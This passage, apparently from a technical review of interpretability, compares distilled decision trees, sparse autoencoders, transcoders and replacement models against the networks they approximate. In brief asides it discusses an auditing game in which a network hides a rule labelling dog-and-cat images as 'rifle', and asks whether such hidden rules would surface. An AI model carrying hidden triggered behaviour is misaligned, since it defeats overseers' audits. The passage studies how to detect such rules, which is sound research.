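Researchers can train a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, to give the network's answers, rather than build a replacement from the network's own weights or units. The result is an interpretable approximation, which Goh said his team was not interested in building. It would still meet his definition if it scored as well as the network.

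Researchers call this method distillation, with the network as the teacher and the simpler model as the student. Ordinary training compares a model's output with the correct answer, while distillation compares it with the teacher's output, usually with all of the teacher's probabilities. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, training tries to make this quantity small:

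```
loss = − sum over all answers i of  p_i × ln(q_i)
```

The loss equals the KL divergence plus an amount that the student can't change, so it is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label. The small classifier described earlier gave one photograph 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, so a student can learn that this cat looks more like a dog than like a fox. To give such details more weight, researchers often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 4, the three probabilities become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

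### A tree that reads handwritten digits

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, distilled an image classifier into a tree. At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and turns it into a probability of going right instead of left:

```
probability of going right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))
```

Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree outputs those of the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. In a tree of depth eight, eight weighted sums therefore explain any answer. People can view each set of weights as a picture. In a smaller tree, one branching point separated 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to cover every branching point.

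Frosst and Hinton also tried the method on a dataset of capital letters, with a group of networks as the teacher:

| Data | Teacher's accuracy | Tree trained on true labels | Distilled tree | Possible disagreement between teacher and distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% | 2.45–4.03% |
| Capital letters | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 14.9–23.1% |

Distillation made both trees more accurate, but neither matched its teacher, so both fail Goh's definition. The paper gives no agreement rates, so the last column shows the range of rates consistent with the accuracies of each tree and its teacher.

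For the digits, Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the network's predictions and the true labels. Where the network was wrong, the labels pulled the tree away from the network's answer. This suited their purpose, which was to get a more accurate tree to use in the network's place, and they write that it "works in a completely different way". It would be a flaw in a tree meant to expose the network's mistakes. Their tree for the board game Connect 4 first separates games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre. This may be a useful fact about Connect 4, but it doesn't establish that the network it learned from made the same distinction.

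### A tree that plays Pong

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, had more success with a network that plays the video game Pong. The network had learned from the score, by trial and error, so there were no correct moves to use as labels. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. The network plays some games, and a program records each situation and the network's move.
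2. The program trains a decision tree on these records.
3. The tree plays some games, and the program records what the network would have done in each situation that arises.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones, trains another tree and returns to step 3.

Step 3 is necessary because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would never have got into. VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a bad move would be costly:

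```
weight of a situation = expected score after the network's move
                        − expected score after the worst possible move
```

After 80 rounds of ten games, the best tree had 769 nodes and won all 21 points, as the network did. An older method that counts every mismatched move equally needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

The tree meets Goh's definition if the score replaces accuracy, but it isn't quite a drop-in replacement. The network takes the screen image as input, while the tree needs seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, which another program has to extract.

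It is much less clear that the tree makes the same moves as the network. Bastani and colleagues don't report how often the two agree, and VIPER's training gives little weight to moves that hardly affect the score. When the ball is far away, for example, the paddle can probably wander without losing a point. Giving such moves little weight may be a large part of why the tree can be so small.

The paper also gives a theoretical example in which the student that agrees with the teacher more often scores lower. To put numbers on it, suppose a corridor has positions from −9 to 9, with a prize of 29.5 beyond the right-hand end and nothing beyond the left. The teacher starts at 0, walks left and takes a side door at −8 to collect a prize of 30. A student that always walks left makes the teacher's move at nine of the ten positions it visits, but misses the door and gets nothing. A student that always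 walks right makes the teacher's move at only one of its ten positions, but gets 29.5. Someone who wants prizes should choose the second student, but they would learn almost nothing about the teacher's route from it.

Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree with 31 nodes to imitate a network that played a simplified version of Pong, where the opponent is a wall. Both played perfectly in tests. The researchers then used a program that checks logical formulas to search all permitted starting positions, and found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not lose from that position, though it may have had other weaknesses that nobody could check for.

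The researchers repaired the tree by adding a node that chose a safer move, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. This proof is a strong reason to run the tree instead of the network. But it covers only the tree, so an engineer who kept running the network would have no such guarantee.

A perfect score can also be too easy to reach. Another task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. A tree with a single yes-or-no test got the maximum score of 200, as did the network. In a harder task, making a simulated animal run, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189.

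Trees of this size are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always look up the rules behind a single move by a VIPER tree, but can't work through a deep tree themselves. The 769 nodes may be more than the game requires, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

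### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

A decision tree might disagree with its teacher because it is too simple to copy the network. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, ruled out this explanation by giving a student network the same architecture as its teacher. The student could then in principle have copied the teacher exactly by learning the same weights.

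Distillation worked as expected with a small network that classified handwritten digits. The teacher had been trained on only 200 images and was about 85 percent accurate. When the student had enough extra images to learn from, it gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99 percent of new images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

The results were much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A student of ResNet-20, a standard network, agreed with its teacher on only about 77 percent of new photographs. When Stanton and colleagues tested different training images, the best result was 86 percent, with five larger networks combined as the teacher. In some experiments the student was more accurate than its teacher. They note that this can happen only if distillation has failed, because a perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's accuracy.

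Even an agreement rate of 86 percent can make a student look more faithful than it is, because two accurate models agree wherever both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second teacher independently and distilled a student from it. This student never received the first teacher's outputs, but it often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did. In those cases, most of the agreement came from general competence. The same comparison would be useful for a decision tree. If a tree distilled from another network agrees with the original network just as often, the first tree's agreement rate is weak evidence that it learned anything specific to the original network.

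Stanton and colleagues considered several explanations for the poor copies. Making the student larger hardly helped, and the problem also appeared with another network design, a larger image dataset and film reviews. That left two main possibilities. The student might not have had enough examples to determine how the teacher behaves on other inputs, or training might have failed to make the student match the teacher even on the examples it had.

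More varied examples improved agreement only slightly. Training was the larger problem, since students often failed to match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. When the researchers altered those images heavily by rotating, flipping and recolouring them, agreement on them fell to about 60 percent. With ordinary images, the ResNet-20 student reached 79 percent after 300 passes through the data and 83 percent after 5,000.

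They then started the student part of the way towards the known solution:

```
starting weights = λ × teacher's final weights + (1 − λ) × random weights
```

With λ at 0.25 or below, training converged to different weights, and the student disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, the student agreed with the teacher on nearly 100 percent of the training images. A good copy existed, but the usual training method couldn't find it without a large head start.

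A decision tree can't have this head start because it has no weights that correspond to the network's. Soft trees learn by the same kind of gradual adjustment as networks, so they may get stuck in a similar way. VIPER builds its trees one split at a time, so the finding may not carry over to them. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses the network's internal signals as well as its outputs. In theory, this makes finding a matching tree much faster than learning one from examples or queries alone. The method requires the network to represent the tree's intermediate steps in a usable form, which is not guaranteed.

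Two studies confirm that students remain imperfect copies but differ on whether closer copies perform better, so better performance is not a reliable sign of a closer copy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never agreed completely with teachers of the same design, but those that agreed more also gained more from distillation, including when training data were scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on reasoning problems and found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between agreement and performance. On two sets of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more with their teachers did worse.

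### Simplified models on new kinds of data

An agreement rate, even a high one, applies only to inputs like those in the test. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied what happens on other inputs. They simplified one part of a network and left the rest unchanged instead of training a separate student, so the simplified model started much closer to the original than a distilled tree would.

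Their first networks were small language models that learned to close brackets in the right order. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent bracket still open. It does this in its second attention layer, by comparing a list of 32 numbers for the current position with a similar list for each earlier position.

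Friedman and colleagues kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most, a common way to make a network's signals easier to inspect. With four directions instead of 32, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of nesting. On patterns that had not appeared in training, it often disagreed with the original, which remained almost perfect. The researchers tested short and long sequences separately because the familiar patterns were all short.

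Matching brackets always have an even number of characters between them, so the network can rule out many positions by tracking whether the nesting depth is odd or even. The errors suggest that the simplified model kept this information, which was enough for the familiar patterns, but lost some of the detail that separates, say, depth four from depth six.

Another simplification restricted the attention layer to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original well on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

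The second experiment used larger networks that were trained on Java to predict the next character in computer code, then tested on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original network got right. Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages, with the largest gaps on words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy such words, reduced agreement on them to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in another language. But agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so it does not always fall on new kinds of data.

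These networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects. A decision tree has even less in common with the network it imitates than a simplified network has with the original, so there is little reason to assume the tree will match the network on data unlike the examples it learned from.

In the auditing game, the result would depend on the examples used to train the tree. A tree distilled on ordinary photographs would probably not learn that the network labels a dog and a cat together as "rifle". But distillation doesn't need correct labels, so the auditor could also use photographs from elsewhere, or paste animals and objects together at random. If some of the pictures contained both animals, the network would label them "rifle" and the tree could learn the rule. The auditor could find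 the rule this way without suspecting it, but would need to include the right combination by luck or by trying a great many.

### Whether an approximation can explain the original

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* against using approximations as explanations at all. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

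The first step depends on what "equal" means. Schlüter's exact trees compute the same functions as their networks, at least in theory, but have a very different form. A readable program could likewise compute the same function as a network whose weights remained unreadable. Rudin's conclusion would still hold, since people could discard the network and run the program. Her argument doesn't count against Olah's project, because he hoped for exactly that, but it does count against approximations that people use to explain a network that still makes the decisions.

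Rudin also argues that good agreement isn't enough, because an explanatory model can make the same predictions using different information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the simple model could predict the scores fairly well and still misrepresent how COMPAS computes them.

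Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. By Goh's definition, those rules would be a faithful replacement for COMPAS. Rudin doesn't claim this, and doesn't need to, because she proposes to stop using COMPAS.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends approximate explanations by comparing them with idealized models in science, which misrepresent their subject on purpose but still help people understand it. Students who learn Newton's mechanics gain some real understanding of why objects fall, although the theory is not strictly true. In Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they grasp the relevant causal patterns well enough to use them. An explanation can provide this without matching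 the model it explains everywhere or computing its answers the same way.

His main example is LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. LIME makes many altered versions of an input, records the original model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In one well-known case, it showed that a classifier for wolves and huskies was relying on snow in the background. The weighted sum was a poor copy of the classifier as a whole, but it revealed a fault that the classifier's developers could fix. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract with the same argument, states explicitly that the original model still makes the decisions.

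Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false assumption doesn't by itself make an explanation bad, but asks what would make one acceptable. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions make almost no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the law helps people see what matters. By contrast, a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution on the assumption that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. The institute later dropped the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. The assumption gave a distorted picture of where the pollution came from, which the model was partly meant to show.

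Sullivan proposes several tests for explanations of AI models. The strictest requires the explanation to give the same output as the original model for every input (input-output equivalence). Another removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the original's decision stays the same. Unlike a comparison of outputs, this test reveals something about the original's reasons, and an explanation can pass it for one decision but fail it for another. A weaker version of either test requires only a minimum probability of success. Sullivan doubts that even 80 percent would be enough when people want the actual reason for a decision, and concludes that LIME and similar methods often fail as idealizations. She therefore rejects Rudin's general argument but shares much of Rudin's distrust of current methods.

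The two sides are partly talking about different uses. An approximation can be good enough for developers who want to know roughly what a classifier relies on, and they can check the result on the classifier itself, for example by removing the snow. Rudin's objection is much stronger when a court or hospital gives someone the reason for a particular decision, because an explanation that is right about most people may be wrong about that person.

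When a decision tree replaces the network, the tree's rules are the real reasons for its decisions, however often the network would have decided differently. The tree should then be judged by whether its decisions are good, and by that standard VIPER's repaired tree for the simplified Pong game is a good replacement. The idealization argument doesn't support replacing the network, because it assumes that the network is still running. An approximation that ignores a rare situation may help people understand the network, but if it replaces the network, it will act wrongly whenever that situation arises.

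An auditor who reads a tree to learn what the network might do needs more from it than either group does. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, and they have correction terms and other laws for those conditions. Nobody has a comparable guide to where a distilled tree stops matching its network, and in the auditing game the inputs where it fails could be the ones that matter.

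## Substituting sparse features into a language model

Most current attempts to replace a network with a more readable model involve language models. Unlike a distilled decision tree, these replacements keep much of the original network. Researchers swap one kind of component for something they hope to understand, then measure how much the predictions change.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer usually contains attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for other units, called features, hoping that each responds to only one.

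### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces for one token) and rewrites them as a mixture of a few features from a very large set. Gorton used one to find the curve detectors missing from InceptionV1's neurons. With *x* for the activations and *z* for the strengths of the features, a basic version computes

```
z  = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b) + c)
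x' = W_dec · z + b
```

The matrix W_enc determines how strongly each feature responds, and W_dec holds the list of numbers that each feature contributes to the copy *x'*. Training tries to make this quantity small:

```
loss = |x − x'|²  +  λ × (sum of all strengths in z)
```

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most of the strengths at zero so that people only have to look at a few active features.

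The penalty also makes the active features too weak. For a single feature whose correct strength is *a* and whose assigned strength is *z*, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a strength of 1.0 comes out as 0.9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by keeping only the *k* largest strengths, setting the others to zero and training on the reconstruction error alone.

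A small error with few active features doesn't prove that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible signal its own feature. It would copy each signal perfectly with one active feature but explain nothing, like an exact decision tree with trillions of leaves.

A sparse autoencoder also can't take over any of the network's work, because the original layers still have to compute the activations that it rewrites. A transcoder can, because it starts from an MLP's input:

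```
sparse autoencoder:   activations   →  a few features  →  copy of the same activations
transcoder:           MLP's input   →  a few features  →  prediction of the MLP's output
```

The training loss has the same form, with the MLP's output as the target. After training, the transcoder can replace the MLP.

People usually work out what a feature means by reading texts on which it is active, and their descriptions can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored highly under an earlier scoring method. A substitution test uses the feature's exact activation strengths, not its description, so a good result doesn't show that people have understood the feature correctly.

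### How researchers score a substitution

The most common score is the next-token loss, where lower is better. Researchers run the model on real text and average −ln(p) over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They then measure the loss again with the substitute in place.

The increase is difficult to judge by itself. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from ablating the part, which usually means setting its output to zero:

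```
loss recovered = (ablated loss − substituted loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)
```

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss 10.0 and the substituted loss 2.16. The loss recovered is 7.84 / 8, or 98 percent, even though the substitution raises the loss by 8 percent and lowers the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) from 13.5 to 11.5 percent.

The formula is the same as for the handwritten curve detectors, but it can be misleading here. Ablating a whole layer's signals can ruin a language model's performance, so almost any substitute will do much better than ablation.

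Next-token loss has the same weakness as accuracy, because it compares the substitute with the text, not with the original model. If the original gives the correct tokens at two positions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the substitute gives them 0.25 and 0.5, the average loss is unchanged although both predictions have changed. KL divergence would reveal the difference. On text sampled from the original model, the average increase in loss would equal the KL divergence, but on text written by people the two can differ.

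Another measure is how often both models predict the same top token. This agreement rate needs a baseline, because much of the agreement can come from the parts that weren't replaced. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports on a hybrid that kept all of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights except those in the MLPs, which presumably came from a related model. The hybrid and the original model predicted the same top token at 71.5 percent of positions.

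Researchers normally calculate all these scores on fixed text, where both models receive the same preceding tokens regardless of what each would have generated. When the models generate their own text, one changed token can alter everything after it, so two models that agree at 95 percent of positions on fixed text may hardly ever generate the same 100-token continuation.

Free generation can also make the replacement look better, if people judge the results by eye. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders and compared pictures generated from the same prompts before and after. The composition, object placement and style stayed the same, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed. The paper calls the pictures "qualitatively the same", which would be good enough for some uses but not for those that need fine detail, such as legible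 street signs.

When a model generates its own text, it may also reach inputs unlike any the substitute learned from. VIPER had to solve the same problem for its decision trees in Pong.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, then one of the leading language models. They trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in passages of only 64 tokens, using activations from about five-sixths of the way through the network. Gabriel Goh, who had answered Wei Dai in 2019, was a co-author.

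The autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by the usual measure. Gao and colleagues put this figure in a footnote and argued against relying on it, because ablation is so destructive that even a very poor account of the model can score highly.

The preferred measure in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is the amount of computing needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. A model's loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly during training, so a small increase in the final loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training. With the autoencoder in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing.

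This number is much more informative than 98.2 percent, and on any reasonable reading the result fails Goh's definition. But it still measures competence, not faithfulness, because a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute could have the same loss as the altered GPT-4 and make quite different mistakes. The result also concerns a single point in the network. The autoencoder made none of the earlier layers readable, although they did most of the computation.

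Smaller open models also get worse when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces their activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the increase in loss for nine models whose original losses were between about 2.5 and 4.5. It ranged from 0.08 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. In a variant, the direction in which the activations varied most bypassed the autoencoder. This made the increase 44 percent smaller for Qwen-2.5-7B but no more than 11 percent smaller for any other model.

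### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further and replaced every MLP in a language model at once. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and studied two models, a small one with 18 layers and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In place of separate transcoders they trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

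```
features at layer m:            a_m  = JumpReLU(W_enc,m · x_m)
predicted MLP output, layer n:  y'_n = sum over all m ≤ n of  W_dec,m→n · a_m
```

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The training loss again adds a reconstruction error and a sparsity term:

```
loss = sum over layers of |y_n − y'_n|²
     + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × size of its output weights × its strength)
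```

The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds hardly more to the second term than a moderately strong one. The term is therefore close to a count of the active features.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several layers, so it can replace a chain of similar features and make the results easier to follow. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Replacing chains with single features also gives the replacement model a different structure from the original.

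Ameisen and colleagues built what they call the replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs and leaving attention unchanged. With their largest transcoder (10 million features) for the 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's 50 percent of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that still cites this figure, reports that the test prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of text.

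The choice of prompts affects how to interpret the 50 percent agreement. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model was right but gave its answer a probability below 80 percent, to leave out "boring" tokens. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because many tokens are easy to predict. Since the original was right on every prompt, the replacement could match it only by also being right, so accuracy fell from 100 to 50 percent. An equally good model trained separately would also have scored below 100 percent, because the selection excluded prompts that the original got wrong and the other model might have got right.

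The difficulty arises partly because errors add up. The transcoder learned from the original network's signals, but in the replacement model each layer receives signals that earlier substitutions have changed. Even on the original signals, the reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model, with 88 active features per token, and about 21.7 percent for Haiku, with 235.

Errors in different layers could also partly cancel, so that the final output matches the original model more closely than the intermediate steps do. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* tested for this by replacing only some of the layers with its adapters. The KL divergence was always lower than when all of them were replaced. If later layers had been correcting earlier errors, partial replacement should sometimes have produced a higher divergence.

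A replacement model can often agree with the original on a narrow set of inputs. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights had the same top token as the original in 98.7 percent of cases. The researchers used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, which is reasonable for studying that task but gives little evidence about agreement on general text.

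### An exact match on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues did most of their analysis with a second construction, the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly but only for one prompt. They first run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the factors it uses to rescale its signals. They keep these values fixed. They also record how far each transcoder prediction is from the true MLP output and add the difference back as an error term:

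```
true MLP output:      (3.0, −1.0)
prediction:           (2.5, −0.8)
error term:           (0.5, −0.2)
prediction + error:   (3.0, −1.0)
```

The first layer now gives the same output as before, so the second receives the same input, and so on to the logits. (Rounding can still affect the last digits.)

This match would occur with any transcoder, however bad. If every prediction were zero, the error terms would contain the whole MLP output, and the final answer would still match the original model's. Matching on the prompt is therefore not evidence of the features' quality.

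The local replacement model also needs many error terms. For a 20-token prompt, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per position, would need 184,320. Nobody has interpreted these error terms, and they are correct only for that prompt. Computing them requires running the original model first, so the local replacement model can't be used on its own in place of the original.

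Substituting sparse features into a language model lets researchers trace how the features contributed to a particular answer. When attention and rescaling are held fixed, the input to each feature, before its threshold is applied, is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. In their main example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

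The researchers also estimate how much of the graph the error terms account for. The replacement score measures how much influence runs from the input to the output entirely through features. In one example, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders. In another example, Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious code, and almost every node on the disguised words was an error term. The researchers could not trace the source of the refusal, although the local model reproduced it.

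Fixed attention hides other steps. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model attended to that word. For multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise leaves out how the model selected the correct option.

The graph describes the local model, so researchers have to test it against the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Comparing the models only on the unchanged prompt could not have revealed these discrepancies. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates that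 a cross-layer transcoder can also match a network's behaviour through a different circuit.

An auditor can use the local replacement model to investigate an answer that already looks suspicious. If a language model had a hidden rule, the local model would reproduce the rule's effect on any prompt that triggered it. But the rule might be in the error terms, and a graph made from another prompt might not show it at all.

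### Substitutes designed to lose less

For each token, a transcoder with 32 active features can output only a weighted sum of 32 fixed vectors plus a constant, while the MLP it replaces has no such limit. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) argues that this restriction is a major reason for the loss of performance. It proposes a mixture of decoders, which applies sparsity to whole sublayers instead of single neurons.

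The layer contains tens of thousands of "experts", of which only a few are active for each token. Each expert is a complete linear transformation of the MLP's hidden units. Storing them separately would be impractical. For one layer of the smallest GPT-2, 21,490 experts would need about 51 billion numbers. Oldfield and colleagues instead give all the experts one shared matrix and let each expert rescale its outputs in its own way, which takes about 19 million numbers. The calculation reduces to

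```
output = (sum of the active experts' scaling factors) × (shared output of the hidden units)
```

with the multiplication done separately for each number in the output.

The experiments used four models with up to 3 billion weights and replaced one layer at a time. Mixtures of decoders had a lower next-token loss than transcoders at every level of sparsity, and their loss hardly rose even with very few active experts. Their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. The experts did about as well as transcoder features in tests of whether single units respond to recognisable topics, such as categories of news.

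The improvement makes the model harder to read, which these tests don't measure. People may be able to say when an expert is active, but what it does depends on the shared output, to which all 3,072 hidden units can contribute. Like a leaf of the exact decision tree, an expert identifies a kind of input and then applies a formula too large to read. The experiments also don't show what would happen if someone replaced every layer.

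In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether researchers need new features at all. They kept only the most active of a model's own neurons at each layer, typically 32 to 128 per token, and trained a linear correction for the output. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the full replacement with this correction had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

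So a smaller error inside the network doesn't always mean a closer match to the original model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison may favour the neurons, however, because they trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, while the usual transcoder loss measures only the error in the MLP outputs. The neurons did badly without any correction, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found.

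The neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they activated most strongly, but harder when they activated more weakly. They were also much worse at picking out specific two-word phrases such as "social security". In the models' later layers, more than half of the transcoders' feature activations usually came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

### Splitting up the weights of a whole model

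A method from the interpretability company Goodfire divides the network's weights into parts instead of imitating its signals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method writes each of the model's 24 attention and MLP weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. The matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back are left out.

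About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, and on average only 205 had any importance for a given token. A leftover matrix contains whatever the pieces fail to capture. It is a kind of error term, but unlike Anthropic's error terms, which have to be recalculated for each prompt, it stays the same for every input.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss without the leftover matrices and translated it into training computing, as Gao and colleagues had done:

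| Pieces in use | Next-token loss | Equivalent share of training computing |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row nearly matches the original's loss, but it uses all the pieces on every token, so it explains little about any one prediction. Even its 0.01 increase in loss corresponds to losing nearly a fifth of the training. The fourth row uses about 205 pieces per token, which is closer to what a reader needs, but its loss is 0.23 higher than the original's.

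These figures should be compared only cautiously with the 10 percent for GPT-4. They look good given that they involve nearly the whole network rather than one layer, but GPT-4 was vastly larger, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the measure is comparable only between models trained with similar efficiency. On the MLPs of the same small model, their method lost less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives.

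The researchers added a harsher test, in which a program searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces in combination. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and the model's text was still not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, so tokens that were likely under the original model had almost no chance of appearing. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but the result shows that pieces with no apparent importance for a token can matter a great deal in combination.

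### The remaining gap and rounding noise

None of these replacements meets Goh's definition for a whole language model. The local replacement model matches the original's output exactly, but it works for only one prompt and still needs the original. Mixtures of decoders come close to meeting the definition for one layer. Goodfire's pieces come within 0.01 of the original's loss, but only for a very small model and only when all the pieces are used.

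Most of these studies report next-token loss or KL divergence rather than exam scores, so some replacements might still satisfy Goh's wording on an easy test. Compressed models often do, even when many of their answers change.

Substituting an autoencoder also changes the model's output much more than rounding noise does. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the GPU type typically shifts the logit gap between two tokens by 0.06. With two equally likely tokens, that shift produces a KL divergence of about 0.0005, and with a clear favourite it produces less. If we use the increase in loss as a rough estimate of the KL divergence, even the autoencoder substitution with the smallest increase, 0.08, has a divergence more than 150 times as large. Since the share of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, that substitution would change more than ten times as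 many tokens as changing the GPU type.

The comparison with Anthropic's 50 percent is less direct because the prompts were difficult. Rounding would change more tokens on those prompts than in ordinary text, but a shift of 0.06 could hardly reverse half of the answers. In the *DiFR* experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched across different hardware.

More precise arithmetic can reduce rounding noise, but it would leave a substitute's errors almost unchanged. Adding features does help. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added features, but their formula fitted much better when it included some error that no number of features would remove. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need more features to reach the same error, so a method that nearly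 works on a small model may work less well on a large one.

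## Small networks where different circuits give the same outputs

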